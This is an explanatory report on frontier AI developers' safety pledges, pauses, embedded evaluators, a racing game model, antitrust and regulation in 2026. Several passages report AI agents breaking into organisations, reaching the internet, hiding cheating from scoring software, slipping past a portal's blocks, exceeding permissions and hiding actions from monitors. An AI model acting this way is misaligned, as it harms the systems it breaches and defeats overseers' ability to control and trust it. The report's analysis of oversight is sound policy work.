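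The new condition would rarely be met in a close race. Suppose three developers are within three months of one another, and each will pause only if it is six months ahead. None of them will pause, even if all three consider the next model dangerous. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Anthropic also tells investors that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to speed up its own research. But it warns them that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities.

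OpenAI had already made its safeguards partly dependent on its rivals in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that any such change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to announce the change. It also removed persuasion from the capabilities its framework covered, so a model's skill at manipulating people could no longer trigger the framework's safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges, which suggests that the problem goes beyond two companies.

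These changes have a reasonable defence. A company is more honest if it withdraws a promise it has concluded it would not keep, and a pause by one developer may achieve little if the others continue. But a commitment is meant to hold even when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage. These commitments changed as competition increased, which the theory of amoral drift predicts.

### The pauses of 2026

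The best evidence that developers can restrain themselves also comes from that year, when OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work on their models and OpenAI shelved a product.

OpenAI acted first. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it said it had also paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

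Of the pauses, this one came closest to an if-then commitment, because a threshold was part of the reason for it. But it delayed Astra only briefly. OpenAI began to release the model on 3 September and gave only a small group access to its full hacking abilities.

Anthropic described its own measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After discovering that its models had broken into three organisations, it stopped external cybersecurity tests. For several weeks it also paused the riskier environments in which its models practise tasks during training.

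OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and restricted their use inside the company. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed test systems. They found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. Some of these weaknesses let the agents reach the live internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI found no route that agents could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors.

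OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced this on 23 October. People outside the company therefore could not examine the new defences before training resumed. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the pause also helped other companies protect themselves.

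The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review they did at OpenAI earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in its internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

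| Action | Trigger | Who decided | Main cost | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Hugging Face attack, possible "critical" cyber capability | OpenAI | Two weeks of some training, a longer delay to one large run | Mostly OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic's paused environments and tests | Models had broken into three organisations | Anthropic | Several weeks of some training and testing | Mostly Anthropic's own account |
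| OpenAI's September pause | Research model reached the internet | OpenAI | 11 days of work on its most capable models | The Brotli flaw, but not OpenAI's internal repairs |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | OpenAI | Sales of a finished or nearly finished product | That the model was not on sale, but not the test results |

The September pause lasted eleven days, about 3% of a year, so it probably gave competitors little lasting advantage. OpenAI says it then resumed training and internal use, so customers could presumably keep using products already on sale during the pause. Shelving the release may have been a greater sacrifice, but safety and profit still partly coincided, because an agent that exceeds its permissions could harm paying customers.

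These actions still reduced risk, whatever the motives. They show that a developer will stop for days or weeks after something has visibly gone wrong. Nobody has yet seen a frontier developer let a rival catch up by stopping for a year over a danger that has caused no incident. Bengio and colleagues wanted commitments that would apply before harm occurred.

The reports in The Straits Times and The Tribune also don't say whether OpenAI's managers or the Foundation's safety committee decided to stop and restart training. The decision would be evidence that the structure works if the committee made it, but if managers did, it would show only that they favoured a pause on that occasion.

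### A critic joins OpenAI's safety committee

In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to this committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, and has since worked on AI standards for the American government. The OpenAI Foundation explained that he can attend the business's board meetings but cannot vote.

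In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He thinks developers may be able to fully automate AI research within several months to several years. AI systems could then improve their successors so quickly that people could not make them safe in time. He also worries that training agents to earn as much reward as possible may teach them to evade human control and hide the evidence.

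Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Together, these figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, if nothing has gone wrong before then. He stresses that they are personal beliefs and don't come from a precise model. Even so, it is remarkable for a director to publish such figures about his own industry. Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano took the post because he believes OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it acted well.

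The appointment only partly meets Tallarita's standard of cognitive distance. Christiano comes from the same research community as OpenAI's scientists, but he describes the danger in starker terms than most directors would. He has no shares in OpenAI. Some readers of his statement on the online forum LessWrong doubted that he would speak out against the company, partly because he had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021 and had not discussed it publicly. He answered their questions there and said that his new role affects how he writes in public.

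Another reader objected that most of the danger arises while a company trains a model and uses it internally, before release. The committee can partly address this, because it oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, and can demand safeguards at either stage. But the agreement with California's attorney general expressly mentions only the power to halt a release, so it is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run if OpenAI's managers objected.

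Christiano wants the public to judge OpenAI and its competitors by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Anyone can see whether a model is on sale, but outsiders would need access to a developer's computers or records to find out whether it has stopped training one. At present they get this access only when the developer agrees.

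## Why do companies acting separately do too little, and can they act together?

A developer that pauses by itself bears the whole cost of the delay, while everyone else shares the benefit of the lower risk. Its rivals can also use the delay to take its customers. Economists call it free-riding when a company benefits from a precaution that another paid for. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) compared AI developers' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

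### A game with two developers

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the incentives. Two developers, A and B, each choose either to take care, which means taking time to test and secure the next model, or to speed up. If they make the same choice, each earns 10. If only one speeds up, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. A disaster would cost each developer D. The chance of a disaster is 5% if both take care, 10% if one speeds up and 15% if both do.

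If D is 30, the expected cost of a disaster to each developer is 1.5, 3 or 4.5. Subtracting that cost from the developer's earnings gives these results.

| | B takes care | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | A 8.5, B 8.5 | A 1, B 11 |
| A speeds up | A 11, B 1 | A 5.5, B 5.5 |

A does better by speeding up, whatever B does. It gets 11 instead of 8.5 if B takes care, and 5.5 instead of 1 if B speeds up. The same is true for B, so both speed up and get 5.5, when they could each have had 8.5 by taking care. They also triple the chance of a disaster, and the table doesn't include the harm to other people.

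A larger D changes the result. Speeding up always adds five percentage points to the chance of a disaster, so it adds 0.05 × D to the developer's expected loss. If the rival takes care, speeding up earns an extra 4, so care is better when 0.05 × D is more than 4, which means D is above 80. If the rival speeds up, doing the same earns 10 instead of 4, an extra 6, so care is better only when D is above 120. Above 120, care is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does.

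When D is between 80 and 120, the right choice depends on what each developer expects of the other. At D = 100, a developer should take care if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. At D = 90, it needs to be more than 75% sure. Leaders who believe they would lose this much in a disaster need assurance that their rival will be careful too, but they don't have to be altruists.

At D = 30, a developer still gains 2.5 by speeding up even when it is certain that its rival will be careful, so assurance is not enough. The developer would also have to lose more than 2.5 for breaking its word, for example through a fine or the loss of customers.

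D could be above 80 if the 10 represents one year's profit, because a disaster that bankrupted the developer could easily cost that much. If the 10 represents everything the developer ever expects to earn, limited liability keeps the shareholders' loss far below 80. D would then be above 80 only for leaders who also count losses outside the company, including the danger to themselves and their families.

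### What the game leaves out

There are more than two frontier developers. If ten of them together added the same ten percentage points of risk, each would add only one point, and with the same earnings the threshold would rise from 80 to 400. Some developers are in rival states, whose governments may value a lead in AI for military reasons and ignore any agreement between American companies.

Leaders also disagree about D and the probabilities. If A believes that D is 130 and B believes it is 30, A will take care and B will speed up, so the more worried company falls behind. The game also gives developers no way to check what their rivals are doing. Real developers can't see one another's training runs either, so a promise to take care gives little assurance, and each may speed up because it wrongly suspects that the other already has.

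The game is too pessimistic because it leaves out the fact that developers compete for years. If a company breaks a promise, the others may refuse to cooperate with it next time. But if AI starts to improve itself quickly, a small lead could become permanent, and the others might not get a chance to respond.

*If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion article in The Business Times, reports that nine of 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition increased. The game predicts this when D is low or when no company trusts the others.

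### A petition and an essay

In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI researchers were among those who signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios reported that one of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said developers had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Altman was more cautious, saying on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to protect itself against new capabilities.

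On 12 September, Dario Amodei used the petition's phrase in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He was worried about the Hugging Face attack, and also that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He wants developers to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so, but he doesn't want developers to stop training models.

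Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so researchers could have learned little from studying them. Current models do both, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This answers the common objection that nobody would know how to use a pause. It also means the benefit depends on how much of the time developers spend on safety.

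His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes station inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by an American law firm, explains that such limits could apply to computing power, to the design of training runs and to the use of AI to improve AI.
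3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step would provide the assurance that matters in the middle range of the game. The second would change what developers are allowed to do, which matters if they are tempted to speed up even when they trust one another. The third deals with rival states, which the game leaves out, but it had a poor start. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

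### The replies from other developers

On the same day, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Demis Hassabis also expressed support. In October he proposed an international body that would assess powerful models and certify them based on their capabilities and risks, as Rai reports.

Elon Musk, whose AI company is xAI (also called SpaceXAI), replied "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That is much weaker than Amodei's proposal. Delaying public release would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running in an internal test.

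Musk also suggested that developers test one another's models before release. A rival has a strong motive to find faults, which an evaluator chosen by the developer may lack. But the rival also has a motive to exaggerate them, and the developer would be reluctant to show a rival anything valuable.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded to the plan without endorsing it. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product.

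If he is right, the reward of 14 for speeding up alone is too high. With D at 30, a developer gains from speeding up alone only if it earns more than 11.5, so customers could restore the incentive to take care by withholding most of the extra 4. As with Tallarita's hope of making safety profitable, this would work mainly for dangers that customers can see.

### What developers had done by December 2026

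Anthropic was the first company to give outside evaluators internal access. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material.

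OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table shows the arrangements with the clearest published terms.

| Developer | Evaluator | Size or length | What the evaluator can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people | Internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Early-stage partnership | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report |
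| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

OpenAI's agreements with its four evaluators fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to and may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire is to get "deep access", a term nobody has defined.

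In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than "employee level" access.

The new programme still gives outsiders much more time than they had before. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI in total and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than their own. OpenAI has also agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which should help readers tell whether Apollo found no problem or was unable to look for one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot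 Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as essential to the arrangement.

Both companies still control who checks them. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes reasonably close to what Amodei promised, but a rival that wanted assurance about OpenAI would learn little from a six-week visit. Evaluators also need a definite standard to check against. They can report that a company tests its models badly, but not that it is developing them too fast until somebody has set a limit on the pace.

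The second step has produced fewer results. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. When Amodei reviewed progress in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he cited Anthropic's evaluators, the White House accord and an incident hotline with China. He looked to legislation for speed limits. This suggests that the developers had not agreed on limits among themselves.

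### Can competition also spread good practice?

Amodei believes rivals also copy one another's precautions, which he calls a "race to the top". Many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

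For example, Altman matched Amodei's promise about evaluators within a day, though no law or contract required it. But OpenAI then carried out a weaker version, which is easy to do when the public hears about a promise but few people read its terms. Like pressure from customers, this mechanism works best for precautions that are visible and fairly cheap.

Amodei admits that a race to the top works better when the responsible company leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls this a bad trade, because rivals copy the pursuit of more powerful AI along with the precautions, and he thinks even the best current precautions are far from adequate. His objection is strong if the precautions don't work for much more capable models, and nobody yet knows whether they will.

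### Why competition law makes a slowdown risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally treat an agreement between competitors simply to produce less as illegal "per se", meaning they condemn it without asking whether it had good effects. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts instead apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits to competition against its harms.

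The difference could decide whether a pacing agreement holds up legally. Holland & Knight distinguish between companies promising to slow down together and companies promising to invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. The second promise is much safer legally, but it leaves each company free to speed up.

Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard a case about an association of engineers that barred its members from competing on price for contracts. The association argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

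Amodei knew about the problem and, in a footnote to his essay, mentioned government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions. Two days after the essay appeared, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or for legislation. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, seeking an injunction and triple damages (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

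The consumers don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite his remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew about the risk. They have no internal documents, and American courts usually require more than rivals saying or doing similar things, so the case may be difficult to win. However, Lehane's statement about several weeks of joint work helps them. In late October the parties were still arguing about whether SpaceXAI could take its part of the dispute to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*).

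Some lawyers think the companies could have avoided much of this. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies should have emphasised joint safety procedures and presented any delay as a consequence of those procedures. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output in the long run and should be lawful.

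### Safe harbours

Officials don't want to grant a general antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes both officials.

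Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a collaboration they are planning. The antitrust agencies could also publish general guidance, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014, when they said that sharing technical information about threats was unlikely to break the law. Developers could use similar guidance to share the details of an agent's escape or a flaw in their testing systems. But the 2014 statement doesn't cover agreements on output or release dates.

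In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a post on the blog aicentral, reports that the agencies asked for views on a replacement in 2026 and that one research group suggested protecting joint research by companies with a combined market share of up to 25%. The largest developers together would probably exceed that share, so this protection might exclude the companies whose restraint matters most. An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, protects registered research ventures only partially, by exempting them from triple damages.

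For its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked competition experts whether agreements to slow down need special treatment. Most opposed an exemption by Congress, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out. Another thought the best policy was to regulate AI in advance, because the developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

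A joint standard can also reduce safety. European carmakers worked together on technology to cut emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. The same could happen in AI if developers agreed on a minimum standard for evaluators or testing and nobody wanted to exceed it.

The law therefore gives developers the most freedom to cooperate in ways that require them to give up the least. They can share information about incidents, fund research together and give the same evaluators access. These steps may be enough if developers' leaders believe a disaster would ruin them personally and the main obstacle is that they don't trust one another. If a developer gains by speeding up even when all the others are careful, they need enforceable limits, and a private agreement on limits carries the greatest legal risk.

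### Do the leading companies want a slowdown for themselves?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but doesn't want Amodei to set the pace. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. David Sacks, a science and technology adviser to President Trump, called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and said the request for an exemption was a pretext for a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

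Amodei's plan gives them some grounds for suspicion. He wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on a better model's answers. Such measures may keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, but they also make it harder for companies that are behind to catch up.

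The danger could be real whatever the motive, and companies that are behind can also gain from a slowdown. If a limit applied only to models more capable than today's best, Anthropic and OpenAI would reach it first and everyone else could narrow the gap. Musk supported Amodei although his own company was behind, which is hard to explain if the plan served only the leaders. But his support is weaker evidence because he didn't expect research to slow.

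A more useful test is who would write the limits and whom they would restrain. Limits would favour the leaders if they froze each company's position or required paperwork that only rich companies could afford. They would be easier to defend if they became stricter as a model became more capable, were set by somebody other than the leading developers, and could be met by a new company on the same terms.

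### What other companies could add

Customers can reduce the reward for speeding up. In the game with D at 30, they would have to remove more than 2.5 of the extra 4 that a developer gains when it alone speeds up. They could ask each supplier whether it has embedded evaluators and what those evaluators are allowed to see. A bank or an airline can ask this in its own contract negotiations, without coordinating with competitors.

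Banks could also contribute their experience, since Amodei's model for embedded evaluators comes from their industry. They know how an outsider can work inside a company for years without leaking its secrets or becoming too friendly with its managers. AI developers and evaluators are now arguing about both problems.

Companies outside the AI industry have already joined developers in one public appeal. In August 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations signed an open letter on AI-enabled cyberattacks, Rai reports. They warned that there might be only months left to strengthen defences and asked organisations to replace outdated technology, fix software flaws and share information about threats. This kind of cooperation raises few antitrust problems and would reduce the damage from a disaster, but it doesn't slow any developer's AI training.

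Other companies would give up more by publicly supporting limits on developers, because many of them want better models soon and a slowdown would delay those models. They also have a free-rider problem, since each would get only a small part of the benefit from its own lobbying. A trade association could split the cost of lobbying among its members if they agreed on what to ask for.

The American nuclear industry has shown that companies can police one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the electricity companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because they saw that another accident anywhere could close every plant. Its inspectors grade members' plants, and the industry's insurer takes the grades into account. But most of these companies had local monopolies, so a careful operator didn't lose customers to a careless one, and a government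 regulator could shut down a plant that ignored the inspectors. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers, and an evaluator that finds a problem can't make them stop.

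## What does regulation add, and what part should business play in making it?

The electricity companies that inspected one another after Three Mile Island were backed by a regulator that could close a plant. Only a government has that kind of power. It can bind every competitor at once, including those that refuse to join a voluntary agreement. It can inspect a developer's systems, force it to hand over documents, punish it for breaking the rules, and negotiate limits with other states. Tallarita's case for public control of irreversible dangers rests on these powers. So far, the European Union and several American states have mostly used them to require disclosure.

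The game with two developers gives an idea of how large a penalty has to be. When a disaster costs each developer 30, a developer gains 2.5 by speeding up against a careful rival and 4.5 by speeding up against a hasty one. If the regulator caught every offender, a fine of 5 would make care the better choice in both cases. If it caught only half, the fine would have to be above 9, nearly as much as the 10 that each developer earns when both make the same choice.

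### The rules for frontier developers

The table compares the main measures. "Operations" are the calculations that computers perform while training a model, and legislators use their number as a rough guide to how capable the model may be.

| Measure | Applies to | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
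| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and critical incidents | No routine inspector, but the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | A new state office, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
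| SB 813 (California) | AI auditors that want state designation | Show competence and independence, report every year | The state's Government Operations Agency | Loss of designation |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, internal checks, outside evaluation, a board committee | Evaluators that the companies work with | None |

The EU's rules are the strongest in the table. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how firmly it will do so. Providers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

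Most large developers use the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the law. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, to send the AI Office a report on each covered model, and in most cases to let outside evaluators test it. They must always consider four risks: help with biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed about three months after it removed persuasion from its own framework, so it now has a duty in Europe to examine harmful manipulation, a closely related danger. xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, but both still have to obey the law.

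The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. This gap is serious because the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were running inside OpenAI. Companies that signed the Code have promised to assess risks during development as well, but a company that never sells a model in Europe has made no such promise.

### What SB 53 makes binding

California deals with internal use more directly. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months.

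SB 53 turns a developer's promises into legal duties, but the developer still decides what to promise. The developer chooses the thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that follow. It can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore allowed Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause in February 2026, as long as it explained why. Unfortunately, this gives developers an incentive to write vague promises, because they are harder to violate than precise ones.

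The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A "critical safety incident" can be death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, or by tampering with or theft of one, or it can be harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Otherwise, a model must have deceived its own developer to escape controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. Public accounts describe the agent getting past the portal's blocks but not deceiving OpenAI, so SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to tell California about the breach. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify, because the agents tried to hide their cheating from the scoring software.

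When the law does apply, developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours in some cases, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary of the incidents, anonymised and combined, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The summary will therefore be of little use to other businesses, such as a power company trying to find out how an agent escaped last month.

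California added rules for auditors in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven skill in assessing AI risks. These auditors may take payment from the company they examine, but the payment can't depend on the result. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

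Neither measure provides the missing inspector by itself. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) expressly lets developers and deploying companies operate without an audit, but it gives them a reason to get one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can take into account that the company was audited to a recognised standard, although the audit doesn't settle the case.

### How much the penalties hurt

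Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion breaks the law in both the EU and California. The EU could fine it up to 3% of that turnover, or $1.2 billion. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so California would have to prove 1,200 violations to fine it as much. The developer takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes and $1.2 billion about every 11 days.

Even the European fine may be too small to stop a race. If each unit in the game were worth $1 billion, a developer would gain $2.5 billion by speeding up while its rival stayed careful, about twice the fine. The Commission's power to take a model off the market is probably a greater threat, because a developer could lose far more than 3% of its turnover if its European customers had to switch to a competitor.

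The American penalties may still have indirect effects. A developer that breaks its published framework has broken the law, which helps customers renegotiating a contract and shareholders suing its directors. Legal deadlines also seem to have led several developers to publish fuller frameworks, but there is much less evidence that modest penalties change when a company releases a model.

### The White House accord

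The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Super Intelligence" safety accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord adds no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The accord goes further than SB 53 on one point. The companies agreed to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This would cover all the break-ins of 2026, whether or not anybody was hurt. They also agreed to have an internal team and an outside evaluator check the controls, and to make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

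But the accord provides no government auditor and no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. One company could meet the commitment with a permanent team of evaluators and another with a six-week visit. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which might narrow the difference, but they would be writing the standards for their own evaluation. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

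The administration has changed course more than once. In June the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the September accord as a move in the other direction, towards what Trump called corporate "self-policing". Five days after the signing, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027.

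### What falls to other companies, and what the rules leave out

A supermarket that buys access to a frontier model has no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The EU AI Act does regulate companies that use "high-risk" systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas or water. Once those rules apply, these companies will have to follow the supplier's instructions, have competent people oversee the systems, keep logs and report serious incidents. The electricity company's scheduling agents might fall outside this category because they only propose outages and a separate system checks the proposals. Companies must also obey older laws, including those on negligence, data protection and grid security.

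None of the measures in the table limits how fast a developer may improve its models or requires it to get permission before training one. None addresses the danger of thousands of hospitals and banks depending on the same model, because each law covers one developer or one use at a time. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so it would not cover much of the military use of AI. California's incident reports also leave out the slow harms that worried many Delphi experts, such as concentration of power.

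None of the American measures in the table clearly authorizes an official to stop the release of a dangerous model. The government can still act in an emergency, as it did when it suspended Anthropic's Fable 5, but developers and their customers can't plan for such an order because they don't know what would trigger it.

### Will federal law override the states?

Congress can pre-empt (override) state laws by passing a federal law, but by early December 2026 it had not done so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding.

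The White House then asked Congress to act. Under its March 2026 framework, states could enforce general laws on fraud and child protection but "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). States also could not penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their products. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate development, so the plan would remove the main American rules on extreme risks unless Congress replaced them.

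Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a replacement. Their June 2026 draft would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about building AI. In exchange, licensed auditors with full access to records, staff and systems would have checked the largest developers every six months, and fines would have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). For extreme risks, the draft was arguably better than California's law, which has no compulsory audits and much lower fines. But the audits would have expired along with the freeze after three years.

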